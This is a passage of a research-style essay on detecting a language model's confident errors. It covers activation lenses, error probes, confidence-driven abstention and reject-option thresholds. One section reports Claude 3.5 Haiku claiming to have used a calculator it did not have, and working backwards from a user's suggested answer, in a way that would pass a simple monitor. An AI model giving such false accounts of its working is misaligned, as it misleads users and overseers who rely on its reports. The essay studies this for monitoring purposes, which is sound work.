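| Steps in the question | Correct answers | First linking fact and answer both readable | Answer readable at an earlier layer, among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 609 | 258 | 37% |
| Three | 330 | 185 | 46% |
| Four | 275 | 116 | 70% |

On four-step questions, the answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first linking fact at layer 5.6. This finding is less secure than it may look, because Patchscopes can produce the names of common countries and cities by chance when it reads early layers. One of the filters the researchers used against this noise shrank the gap to less than a fifth of a layer. On two-step questions, the first linking fact still came well before the answer on average, and in GPT-J it did so for questions of every length.

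Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls many related facts at once, some of them at the last token of the question, and that later layers select the answer from these facts. An early trace of the answer would then act somewhat like an intuition. As evidence, they report that disturbing early activations at the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer. The drop was larger in GPT-J, the weaker model, and grew with the number of steps. They also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-step questions correctly after researchers had removed the first fact from them. If direct recall of this kind is common, an answer that appears before its linking fact may come from a shortcut or from a model that reaches the right answer by several routes at once, and we can't tell which from the order alone.

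The table's third column is more relevant to missing steps. Patchscopes found both the first linking fact and the final answer in only 258 (42%) of the 609 correct answers to two-step questions. In some of the other 351, it may have found the linking fact but not the answer. But up to 58% of all the correct answers may have lacked a readable first step, even though the model had learned both facts.

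### Tasks that need no readable step

The J-lens reads a part of the activations that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. Some information enters this space only when the task requires it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* demonstrates this with line-wrapping. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of roughly equal width and asked it to continue in the same format. To break its lines in the right place, the model must track how many characters a line contains.

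The model broke its lines well, yet the J-lens detected essentially no numbers across 11 passages. When the researchers swapped the J-lens directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties, the model still broke its lines in the same place.

The results changed when the researchers asked about the same text in a different way. When they asked how long a line in one passage was, Claude answered "46". Numbers now appeared in the readout at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". So Claude has the count in all three cases, but puts it in a readable form only to report it or to calculate something else from it.

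Grammar provides a similar example. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective next, it supplied one, but the lens did not list "adjective" anywhere. The label appeared only when they asked what part of speech came next.

Asking the model about a missing step shows only whether it can retrieve that step, not whether it did so when it first answered. If "spider" appears when someone asks which animal spins webs, the model may still have answered "8" earlier without retrieving "spider".

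A word can also appear in the readout without the model using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks.

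To find out which tasks need the J-space, the researchers suppressed much of it. At each token, in every layer within a chosen band, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of their two-step questions correctly without this intervention, but almost none when they applied it to the widest band of layers. The model still did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a given passage.

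One-step recall can also depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues list it among the tasks that can proceed without the J-space, but without it, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with no answer options, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. Recall survives when the model only has to recognise the right option, but suffers when it has to produce the answer itself. Some of the collapse on two-step questions might therefore come from trouble recalling the facts rather than trouble combining them.

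Even so, given these results, automatic processing is a poor explanation for a missing "spider" in Sonnet 4.5. Questions of that kind depend heavily on the J-space, unlike tasks such as continuing a text in the right format. A monitor that required a readable count before every line break would constantly raise false alarms, so it would be reasonable not to look for missing steps in such tasks.

### Guesses and invented working

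A step may be missing because the model doesn't know the relevant fact. Liu and colleagues found that when a model got both the combined question and at least one of the separate facts wrong, the first linking fact was readable much less often than in correct answers. It was also readable less often than when the model knew all the separate facts but failed to combine them. A missing first step may therefore be a better sign of missing knowledge than of a failure to combine known facts. When the model failed to combine facts it knew, the later facts and the answer tended to be faint, so a monitor should look for every step, not just the first.

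A written explanation does not guarantee that the model did the work. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing. They add that their method could have missed something, such as the model favouring certain digits because cosines tend to be close to 1 or −1. The same uncertainty applies when the "spider" step appears to be missing.

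In a second version of the problem, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that leads to 4. (In radians, the true value is about 0.76.) The graph showed that Claude had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

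A monitor that checked only for an intermediate value would have passed this answer. The value was in the activations, and Claude wrote it down, but Claude had derived it from the answer that it was supposed to support. One way to catch this is to change the answer the user suggests. When the researchers did so, Claude's working changed to reach the new suggestion. On a problem Claude could do, the square root of 0.64, it reached the same correct result whatever the user suggested.

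### How far a missing step changes the odds

Whether to abstain depends on how often each explanation occurs among right answers and among wrong ones. None of these experiments measured that for confident answers, so the following figures are invented. Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers, of which 900 are right, and the step is missing in 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

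The step is then missing in 240 answers, of which 180 (75%) are right, and found in 760, of which 720 (about 95%) are right. The error rate is higher when the step is missing, at 25% compared with about 5%, but most of those answers are still right. Whether 75% accuracy is good enough depends on what the answer is for.

A formula makes it easier to see where the 75% comes from. Let $a$ be the share of right answers with the step missing, and $b$ the share of wrong answers with the step missing. The odds that an answer is right, given that its step is missing, are

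$$\frac{900}{100} \times \frac{a}{b} = 9 \times \frac{0.2}{0.6} = 3$$

or three to one. The model starts with odds of nine to one because it is usually right when confident, and the missing step divides them by three.

The result is very sensitive to the 20% figure. Throughout this table, the step is missing in 60% of wrong answers, and only the share of right answers missing it changes.

| Right answers with the step missing | Accuracy when the step is missing | Accuracy when the step is found |
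|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 96% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% |
| 20% | 75% | 95% |
| 40% | 86% | 93% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 92% | 82% |

If 5% of right answers lack the step, an answer without it is more likely wrong than right. If 60% do, the same share as among wrong answers, a missing step provides no information about whether the answer is right. If 80% do, a missing step is weak evidence that the answer is right. This could happen if the model has memorised the answers to easy questions and works through the steps only on hard ones.

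Memorised facts, automatic tasks and steps that the tool can't read all raise the share of right answers in which no step is found. Guesses mostly add to the wrong answers without one. A better lens would make a missing step more informative, even if the model stayed the same, because it would find more of the steps behind right answers. The data from Liu and colleagues suggest that a missing step could currently be a poor sign of error. If as many as 58% of right answers lack a readable step, as their two-step results allow, and 60% of wrong answers do, then accuracy without the step is 89.7%, against 90% overall. That upper limit applies to Patchscopes on one small model, and the J-lens might do much better on a larger one.

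The share among wrong answers is harder to measure because a model that is usually right when confident makes few errors to study. With 100 wrong answers, an observed share of 60% is consistent with a true share of about 50% to 70%. If $a$ is 20%, accuracy on answers missing the step would be between 72% and 78%. With only ten wrong answers, these ranges would be far wider.

Mixing different kinds of question can also make a missing step look more informative than it is. Suppose a model is often wrong on questions with a hidden year and usually right on questions with a hidden country, and the lens finds countries more easily than years. Across all the questions, missing steps would correlate with errors, even if they predicted nothing within either kind. The monitor would only be detecting that a question involved a year, which is clear from reading it. A developer should measure both shares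 separately for each kind of question.

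## How well internal signals predict error, and whether models heed them

No published study reports the two shares in that calculation. The nearest evidence comes from probes trained to detect error in general. Researchers build such a probe by grading many answers, recording the model's activations for each, and fitting a weighted sum of those activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. The probe doesn't need a list of expected steps, but it can't identify which step went wrong.

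Researchers usually rate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. But a high AUROC over all answers can mislead. If a calibrated model gives 500 answers at 99% confidence and 500 at 50%, a probe that only copied the model's confidence would score 0.82, although it would add nothing for a developer who already had that confidence. Among the 500 confident answers, it would score 0.5. The AUROC among answers given with equal confidence is therefore the relevant measure for confident answers with a missing step.

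### Confident errors about company accounts

Wang (2026) made this comparison in *Confidently Wrong* using FinQA, a set of about 6,100 questions on excerpts from company filings. A model has to find up to three figures among many others and calculate a change, a ratio or a share. Three open models wrote out their reasoning and then gave a number. Wang had the models answer questions eight more times, with some randomness in their choice of words, and counted an original answer as confident if all eight new answers were within 2% of it.

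The probe's input was the activations two-thirds of the way up the network, averaged over the whole written answer. Wang compared the probe with signals from the output: the token probabilities, and the model's judgment when asked whether its own answer was true or false. The last four rows of the table give AUROCs for confident answers only.

| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
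| Share of answers that were confident | 82% | 36% | 72% |
| Share of confident answers that were wrong | 23% | 15% | 19% |
| Best single output signal | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| All output signals combined | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Probe read before the answer | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Probe read over the whole answer | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

So the activations add information beyond the output signals when the answer is confident, and they add more there than when it is unsure. The probe's lead over the best output signal was about 0.15 among confident answers and about 0.05 among unsure ones. Answers that matched across eight repeats can still differ in confidence, since a model that gives the same number 92% of the time will repeat it eight times in a row about half the time. But the output signals could have picked up these differences, and they did little better than guessing.

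What the probe detects is less clear. It did nearly as well before the model had started its answer, so much of the signal probably comes from the question being of a kind the model often gets wrong. Wang also trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights, which had learned nothing. In a pilot with 800 questions, this probe still reached 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text. The fair baseline is therefore closer to 0.63 than to 0.5, so the true gain is smaller than the table suggests.

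Even so, the gain is large enough to be useful. Among the 30% of Qwen's confident answers that the probe ranked as most suspect, 45% were wrong, compared with about 14% of the rest. That 30% included 60% of the wrong answers and just over 20% of the right ones. The earlier example assumed almost exactly these shares for missing steps, and here a general error probe achieved them on FinQA.

Wang sorted the confident errors by type, and two of the types bear on missing steps. In 38–53% of the errors, the written reasoning contained every figure the calculation needed, but the result was wrong. The probe separated these from right answers with an AUROC of 0.70–0.74, while the combined output signals had an AUROC of 0.50–0.56. A monitor that checked only whether the necessary figures were present would have passed all of these errors. In another 27–38%, at least one necessary figure never appeared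 in the reasoning. These errors look most like a missing step, although the gap is in the text rather than the activations. The probe's lead was smaller here, with an AUROC of 0.66–0.76 against 0.57–0.69 for the output signals.

### Probes on new subjects

A probe that works on one set of questions may fail on the next. Wang trained the probe on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, a set of shorter questions about annual reports, and then did the reverse. The AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals on the new set. Both sets consist of numerical questions about company accounts, so this is a large loss for a small change of subject. (Even a probe trained on TAT-QA itself had no firmly established lead there among confident answers, because each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors.)

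Soham Mirajkar's *Dissecting the Ledger* (2025) gave more hopeful results. A probe trained on questions about revenue and costs clearly separated right from wrong answers about share prices. But the model was GPT-2 XL, which is old and small, and both sets of questions came from artificial templates. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2026) tested statistics that describe the geometry of activations. All of them correlated with factual errors, but they detected errors less well when the data mixed several subjects.

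The best evidence for transfer comes from a probe with much broader training. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers on topics including biographies, court cases and science. Claude then used web search to label each name, date and citation as real or fabricated. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe trained on these labels scored 0.87 on medical questions from a dataset it had not seen, compared with 0.65 for the best measure of the model's uncertainty. On mathematics problems, where there are no names or dates to fabricate, the scores were 0.86 and 0.79. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had no advantage in mathematics.

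Obeso and colleagues did not compare answers at equal confidence, so some of this lead could disappear in the hard case. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, so the cheapest training data isn't enough for a monitor that must read long answers. When they used one model to read text that another had written, the AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A probe that works on another model's text can't depend on the writer's internal computation, so it must be responding largely to the text. That makes it a poor guide to whether the writer took a particular step.

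### When the right answer was a close competitor

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model lacked the right one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how much probability the right answer had at the moment a model began to give a wrong one. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the right answer $c$:

$$P_{\text{mass}}(c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid \text{question})$$

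Here $S_c$ is the set of those tokens. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24%, "C" 13% and "St" 12%, about half in total. But the most probable single token was "Mos", at 31%, so the model began a different answer.

The researchers tested nine models trained to follow instructions, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on short-answer trivia questions. In 16% of their errors, the smallest models still assigned the right answer a total probability of at least 20%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the share was 47%. It rose steadily with size in both model families.

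In about four-fifths of the cases, the model's first token was right and the answer went wrong later, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The measure counts the probability of "Adam" towards Smith, even if the model was never likely to write "Smith" next. Cases like the cathedral, in which the model chose a wrong first token, made up only 3–10% of all errors.

The model's confidence also can't be very high in those cases. If one token has a probability of 99%, all the others share 1%, so a right answer that begins with a different token can't have 20%. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the wrong token's average probability was 57%, so an ordinary confidence threshold would stop many such answers. The confident errors in this study occur when the right and wrong answers begin alike. For example, after writing "George Washington", a large model may put almost all the probability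 on "Carver" even when the right answer is the president.

Yeom and colleagues also compared wrong and right first tokens in cases where the right answer had a total probability of at least 20%. On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most probable correct token averaged 26% in the errors and 78% in the right answers. They conclude that the model gives the right answer similar support in both groups, but spreads it over more spellings in the errors. Although both groups meet the 20% minimum, their own numbers count against similar support. The wrong token averaged 44% in the errors, which leaves at most 56% for the right answer on average, compared with at least 78% in the other group.

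A monitor couldn't use this measure directly, because it requires knowing the right answer. But it shows that output confidence becomes a worse warning of error after instruction training. The probability of a wrong first token stayed near 30% at every size in models without that training, but rose with size in models with it, from 31% to 57% in the Qwen family.

### The lamp that wasn't there

An experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that accepts images, comes closer to testing for a missing step because the tool looked for a named thing. The model answered "yes" to "Is there a lamp in this image?" for all 39 pictures without a lamp. It also answered "yes" every time there was a lamp, and the balance between "yes" and "no" developed almost identically from layer to layer in the two cases. The output therefore did not show which answers were wrong.

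The J-lens did give some sign that the lamp was absent. At the token positions that hold the picture, objects in the picture had a median rank of 16 among the model's 32,000 tokens. The median rank was 111 for the absent lamp and 430 for absent objects that the question didn't mention. With the threshold of 25 suggested earlier, a monitor would detect the typical real object and flag the typical absent lamp as missing. The model could also use this information when the question required it. Asked whether a picture showed a lamp or, say, a dog, it chose correctly in 77 of 78 trials, if "Dalmatian" counts as "dog".

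This is the best available example of a missing item revealing an error that isn't visible in the output, but it's a small one. The medians don't show how many real objects fell below the threshold or how many absent lamps rose above it. The plain logit lens separated the two groups as well, so the result doesn't depend on the J-lens. The lamp is also the object of the question, not a link between two facts. The jump from 430 to 111 shows that mentioning a word makes it more readable, so a monitor could find a step that the question had suggested.

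### Declining by default

If a model's activations contain signs of error, the model might act on them without any monitor. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a mechanism that does something similar. Its attribution graphs contain a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude recognises the name and answers "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stay active and Claude apologises that it doesn't know which sport he plays.

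Researchers tested this by switching on the familiarity features in the Batkin question. Claude then named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. The account is incomplete, because the interventions had to be unusually strong, and switching on the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question.

The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When Claude was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he didn't write. The familiarity features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised his name, although it had no suitable paper to offer. Suppressing these features eventually made Claude decline to answer.

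This kind of failure could easily occur in the hard case. Webs and legs are familiar topics, so the default would probably be off for the spider question whether or not the model had retrieved "spider". The switch responds to how familiar the subject is, and shortcuts are most likely for familiar subjects.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Other models also rely on an internal signal when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four phases, using 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA, each with four possible answers.

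In the first phase, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose an answer and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each choice and used separate questions to adjust these probabilities to match its accuracy. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, abstaining, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or wording. At about 77% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

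Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose modestly, from 63.7% to 69.1%. Wrong answers fell 63%, from 363 to 134, but right answers also fell 53%, from 637 to 300.

The third phase tested cause and effect in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. The researchers averaged its activations on 25 confident and 25 less confident answers, all of them right, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for confidence. Adding this direction to the activations reduced abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for about two-thirds of the effect, and changes in how the model used its confidence accounted for about a quarter. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% when the model abstained most to 53.7% when it abstained least, so the direction strongly controls whether the model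 answers but is a weak guide to whether the answer is right.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to abstain below a stated level of confidence. GPT-4o followed the instruction loosely and abstained more often than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only 46%. Gemma at first hardly abstained at any threshold below 80%, so the researchers had to rephrase the instruction.

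Models therefore use confidence to decide whether to abstain, but Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that models use a more accurate internal signal of error. In Gemma, a probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, no better than the 0.62 from the adjusted probabilities. Once the researchers accounted for confidence, any other information about correctness in the activations didn't help predict abstention.

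### Confidence as readiness to commit

The model's stated confidence is tied even more loosely to the truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, Kumaran compared how well it predicted that decision with how well it predicted the truth:

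$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

If a measure influences abstention only because it tracks correctness, its difference should be near zero. The difference was near zero for adjusted answer probabilities but averaged +0.16 for stated confidence. Models that reason in writing before answering showed the same pattern, on questions ranging from trivia to expert level.

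A positive difference alone doesn't prove that stated confidence contains more than an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence falls below some level, that confidence will predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore took the four models that didn't reason in writing and removed the part of their stated confidence that answer probability could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

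The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed the same split. Right after the model answered, before any mention of abstaining, a probe could predict whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66, about as well as the model's output signals combined. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. Pushing the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

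Both of these studies seem to conflict with Wang's, because in them the activations predicted correctness no better than the output did. One possible reason is that their probes read a single token in multiple-choice trivia, while Wang's averaged over a whole written calculation, where an error could affect the activations at many more points. Some of Wang's gain may also come from recognising hard types of question. Neither of the other studies looked separately at confident answers, where Wang found the largest gain. Nobody has tested all three kinds of signal on the same answers at equal confidence.

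### Unanswerable questions that models answer anyway

The gap between what a probe can detect and what a model does is widest for questions that have no answer. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was given 3,369 questions, including 1,031 that were unanswerable, for example because they were subjective, contradictory or about the future. A probe on the activations just before the reply distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each kind. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

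The model also abstained on 641 (27%) of the answerable questions, so its abstentions did not indicate whether a question had an answer. Among the unanswerable questions, those it answered scored slightly higher on the researchers' measure of unanswerability than those it declined.

The 97.4% probably overstates what the model recognises. The answerable questions came from trivia collections and the unanswerable ones from a separate source, so the probe could have learned to tell the two styles apart. A small language model labelled which replies were abstentions, and people checked only 15 of its labels. As with a lens, a probe can also read a property that the model does not use.

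*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* gives better evidence because Liu, Liu and colleagues (not the team that studied layer order) used matched pairs of mathematics problems. Each pair has a solvable problem and a version of it made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. The researchers told five reasoning models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on 17.9% to 52.5% of the unsolvable problems. Otherwise they either invented the missing information and answered, or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit, often after noting the flaw.

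For most of the models, a probe could distinguish spoiled problems from sound ones with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. When the researchers interrupted the models and asked for an immediate answer, the models replied "I don't know" at least once in 19–47% of the cases that had ended in an invented answer. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models explained correctly in 81–98% of these cases, but that question reveals that something is wrong, so the 19–47% range is the better guide.

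The researchers' monitor, described earlier, made a large difference:

| Model | Abstained on spoiled problems, before and after | Solved sound problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |

The internal signals predicted error well enough to act on, but the models mostly failed to act on them, even with explicit permission to abstain.

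### Whether the model or a monitor should act

Only the lamp experiment looked for something like a missing step. The studies by Wang, by Yeom and colleagues, and by Kumaran, alone and with colleagues, are about whether an answer is right. The tests on Llama and on spoiled mathematics problems are about whether the question can be answered, and a careful reader could notice what is missing from the question. None of them tested whether a model abstains more often when an intermediate step is missing from its activations.

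These tests suggest that nobody should rely on a model to abstain when its answer is confident but an intermediate step is missing, unless it has been trained to do so. The models tested abstained when their confidence was low, and in this case it is high by definition. Asking the model how sure it is would hardly help, because its reply mostly reflects whether it is ready to commit to the answer. Training may make models abstain more often in this case, but until someone shows that it does, stopping these answers will require a monitor outside the model that acts on the missing step.

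Such a monitor would also have weaknesses. Obeso and colleagues' best probes found about 70% of fabricated details in long answers but wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. When they used probes to make models abstain, errors fell meaningfully, but about half of the correct answers were lost too. Passing suspect answers to a person, as Wang proposes, would lose fewer correct answers.

A missing-step monitor might transfer to new subjects better than an error probe, because the J-lens needs only ordinary text, not graded answers. But the effort of naming the expected steps is justified only if the monitor improves on the error probe and output signals combined, among equally confident answers.

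## The rule for answering or abstaining

A monitor that flags a missing step still needs a rule for deciding whether to show the answer. The usual rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and smaller for a rejection, the system should reject an input whenever the probability of error exceeds the rejection penalty. With a rejection penalty of 0.2, it should classify only when its answer has at least an 80% chance of being correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule needs little information. It doesn't matter whether that chance is 88% or 96%, because the system should classify the input either way.

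El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined the two quantities that researchers now use to judge such systems. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system answers question $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

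Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Neither is much use alone, since a system can avoid all errors by never answering. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that this is sometimes the only way to guarantee zero errors, even for simple classifiers on data without noise. A developer therefore has to accept some errors and decide how many.

There are three natural ways to make that choice: set a penalty for abstaining, set a maximum selective risk, or set a minimum coverage. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system abstains when an input's probability of error is above a threshold. The three rules differ only in where that threshold lies.

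With language models, the same approach is usually called selective prediction. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) applied it to scientific claims and biomedical questions with six models. Accuracy varied only modestly between models, while withholding the least confident answers substantially reduced errors.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p - c(1-p)$. Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which gives

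$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses $1+c$, so abstaining loses $1/(1+c)$ times as much as a wrong answer. At $c = 4$ that ratio is 0.2, and the threshold is $1 - 0.2 = 0.80$.

In the earlier example of 1,000 confident answers, 180 of the 240 missing the step were right, as were 720 of the 760 that had it. Abstaining whenever the step is missing cuts coverage from 100% to 76% and selective risk from 10% to about 5%. The table shows whether the lower risk is worth the lost coverage.

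| Cost of an error, $c$ | Threshold | Score if it always answers | Score if it abstains on missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 700 | 640 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 500 | 560 |
| 12 | 0.92 | −300 | 240 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −1,100 | −80 |

Answers with the step missing are right 75% of the time, which is the threshold at $c = 3$. The system should therefore give them at $c = 2$, where the threshold is lower, and withhold them at $c = 4$, where it is higher. At $c = 20$, even answers with the step present are right less often than the threshold, so the best policy is to decline everything and score 0.

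When errors carry a high penalty, the reading can also let the system answer where it would otherwise have to abstain. At $c = 12$, every answer looks 90% reliable without the reading, which is below the threshold of 0.92, so the system would have to decline all 1,000. With the reading, 760 of them clear the threshold and the system can give them. In this example the reading helps most at $c = 9$, where it adds 360 points.

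The threshold for one answer is easy to confuse with the error rate across all answers. At $c = 4$, the highest acceptable risk for any single answer is 20%, and the average over all the answers given should be lower. Under the best policy here, it is about 5%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) recommends a target error rate equal to the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error, which is also 20%. Always answering meets that target, with an error rate of 10%, but it scores only 500.

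### Why the threshold has to sit outside the model

The simplest way to apply the rule would be to tell the model the scores and let it decide. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points per error. The models kept answering almost everything, even on a very hard exam where the highest penalties made abstaining the right choice for most questions.

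Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models can abstain often without following the stated threshold. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models were responding to the wording rather than to how serious an error would be.

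Both studies then took the decision whether to answer away from the model. Wang and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence with the correct threshold and withheld the answers that fell short. On the hard exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but every score was still negative, so declining every question would have been better. The threshold was right, but the models' confidence was far too high, with calibration errors of 47 to 85 percentage points on that exam.

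Chow's rule assumes correct probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it stops being optimal when they are wrong. The remedy is to recalibrate by grading a sample of answers and measuring how often those at each confidence level are correct. Moon asked OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whether its answers were true, and applied a threshold of 0.75 (equivalent to $c = 3$) to the probability it gave. With the raw probabilities, the system lost 0.89 points per question. After recalibration on 100 graded answers it lost 0.04, on 200 it gained 0.02, and on 2,540 it gained 0.04. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred answers, but the final gain was small.

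### Combining confidence with the missing step

With a confident answer and a missing step, it is tempting to give one of the two signals a veto. It is better to treat both as evidence about the same probability and apply a single threshold at the end. A standard way to do this is logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \beta_2\, m$$

Here $q$ is the output confidence, $m$ is 1 if the step is missing and 0 if it isn't, and the developer fits the three weights to graded answers. The step's rank in the lens's list could replace $m$, so that a step at rank 30 would count for less than one at rank 3,000.

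In the running example, a missing step divides the odds that the answer is right by three, and a present step doubles them ($\beta_0 = \log 2$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = -\log 6$). If this holds at every confidence level and the initial confidence is calibrated, the combined probabilities are as follows.

| Output confidence | Step missing | Step present |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 75% | 95% |
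| 70% | 44% | 82% |

At $c = 4$ the threshold is 80%. The system should give the 99% answer even though its step is missing, and the 70% answer because its step is present. A rule that required both high confidence and a visible step would withhold both. The assumption that the reading is equally strong evidence at every level of confidence may well be false. If shortcuts cause most of the very confident errors, a missing step could be much stronger evidence of an error at 99% than at 70%. A developer can test this by adding a term for the product of the two signals and checking whether the fit improves.

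Nobody has published such a fit for missing steps, but Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combined an output signal with an error probe in this way in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. For the output signal, they had each model answer a question ten more times, grouped the answers by meaning and measured how widely they were spread. For some of Qwen's wrong answers to trivia questions, all ten repeated answers had the same meaning, so this signal couldn't separate those wrong answers from right ones, while the probe often could. The table gives the AUROC of each signal over all the trivia answers.

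| Model | Spread of answers | Error probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Combining the probe with the spread of answers helped on two models. On the other two, the combination did slightly worse than the spread alone, which shouldn't happen if the weights are right. With 150 test questions per model, chance could explain it. Another likely cause is that Phillips and colleagues fitted the weights on the same questions they had used to train the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its training questions than on new ones, so the combination would give it too much weight. They acknowledge the problem but expect its effect to be mild. A developer can avoid it by fitting the weights on new questions.

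The approach also did badly on hard medical questions, of which the models got only 17–23% right. Adding the probe to the spread of answers didn't reliably bring the actual error rate on these questions closer to the target, because combining signals can't help much when a model has few right answers to select.

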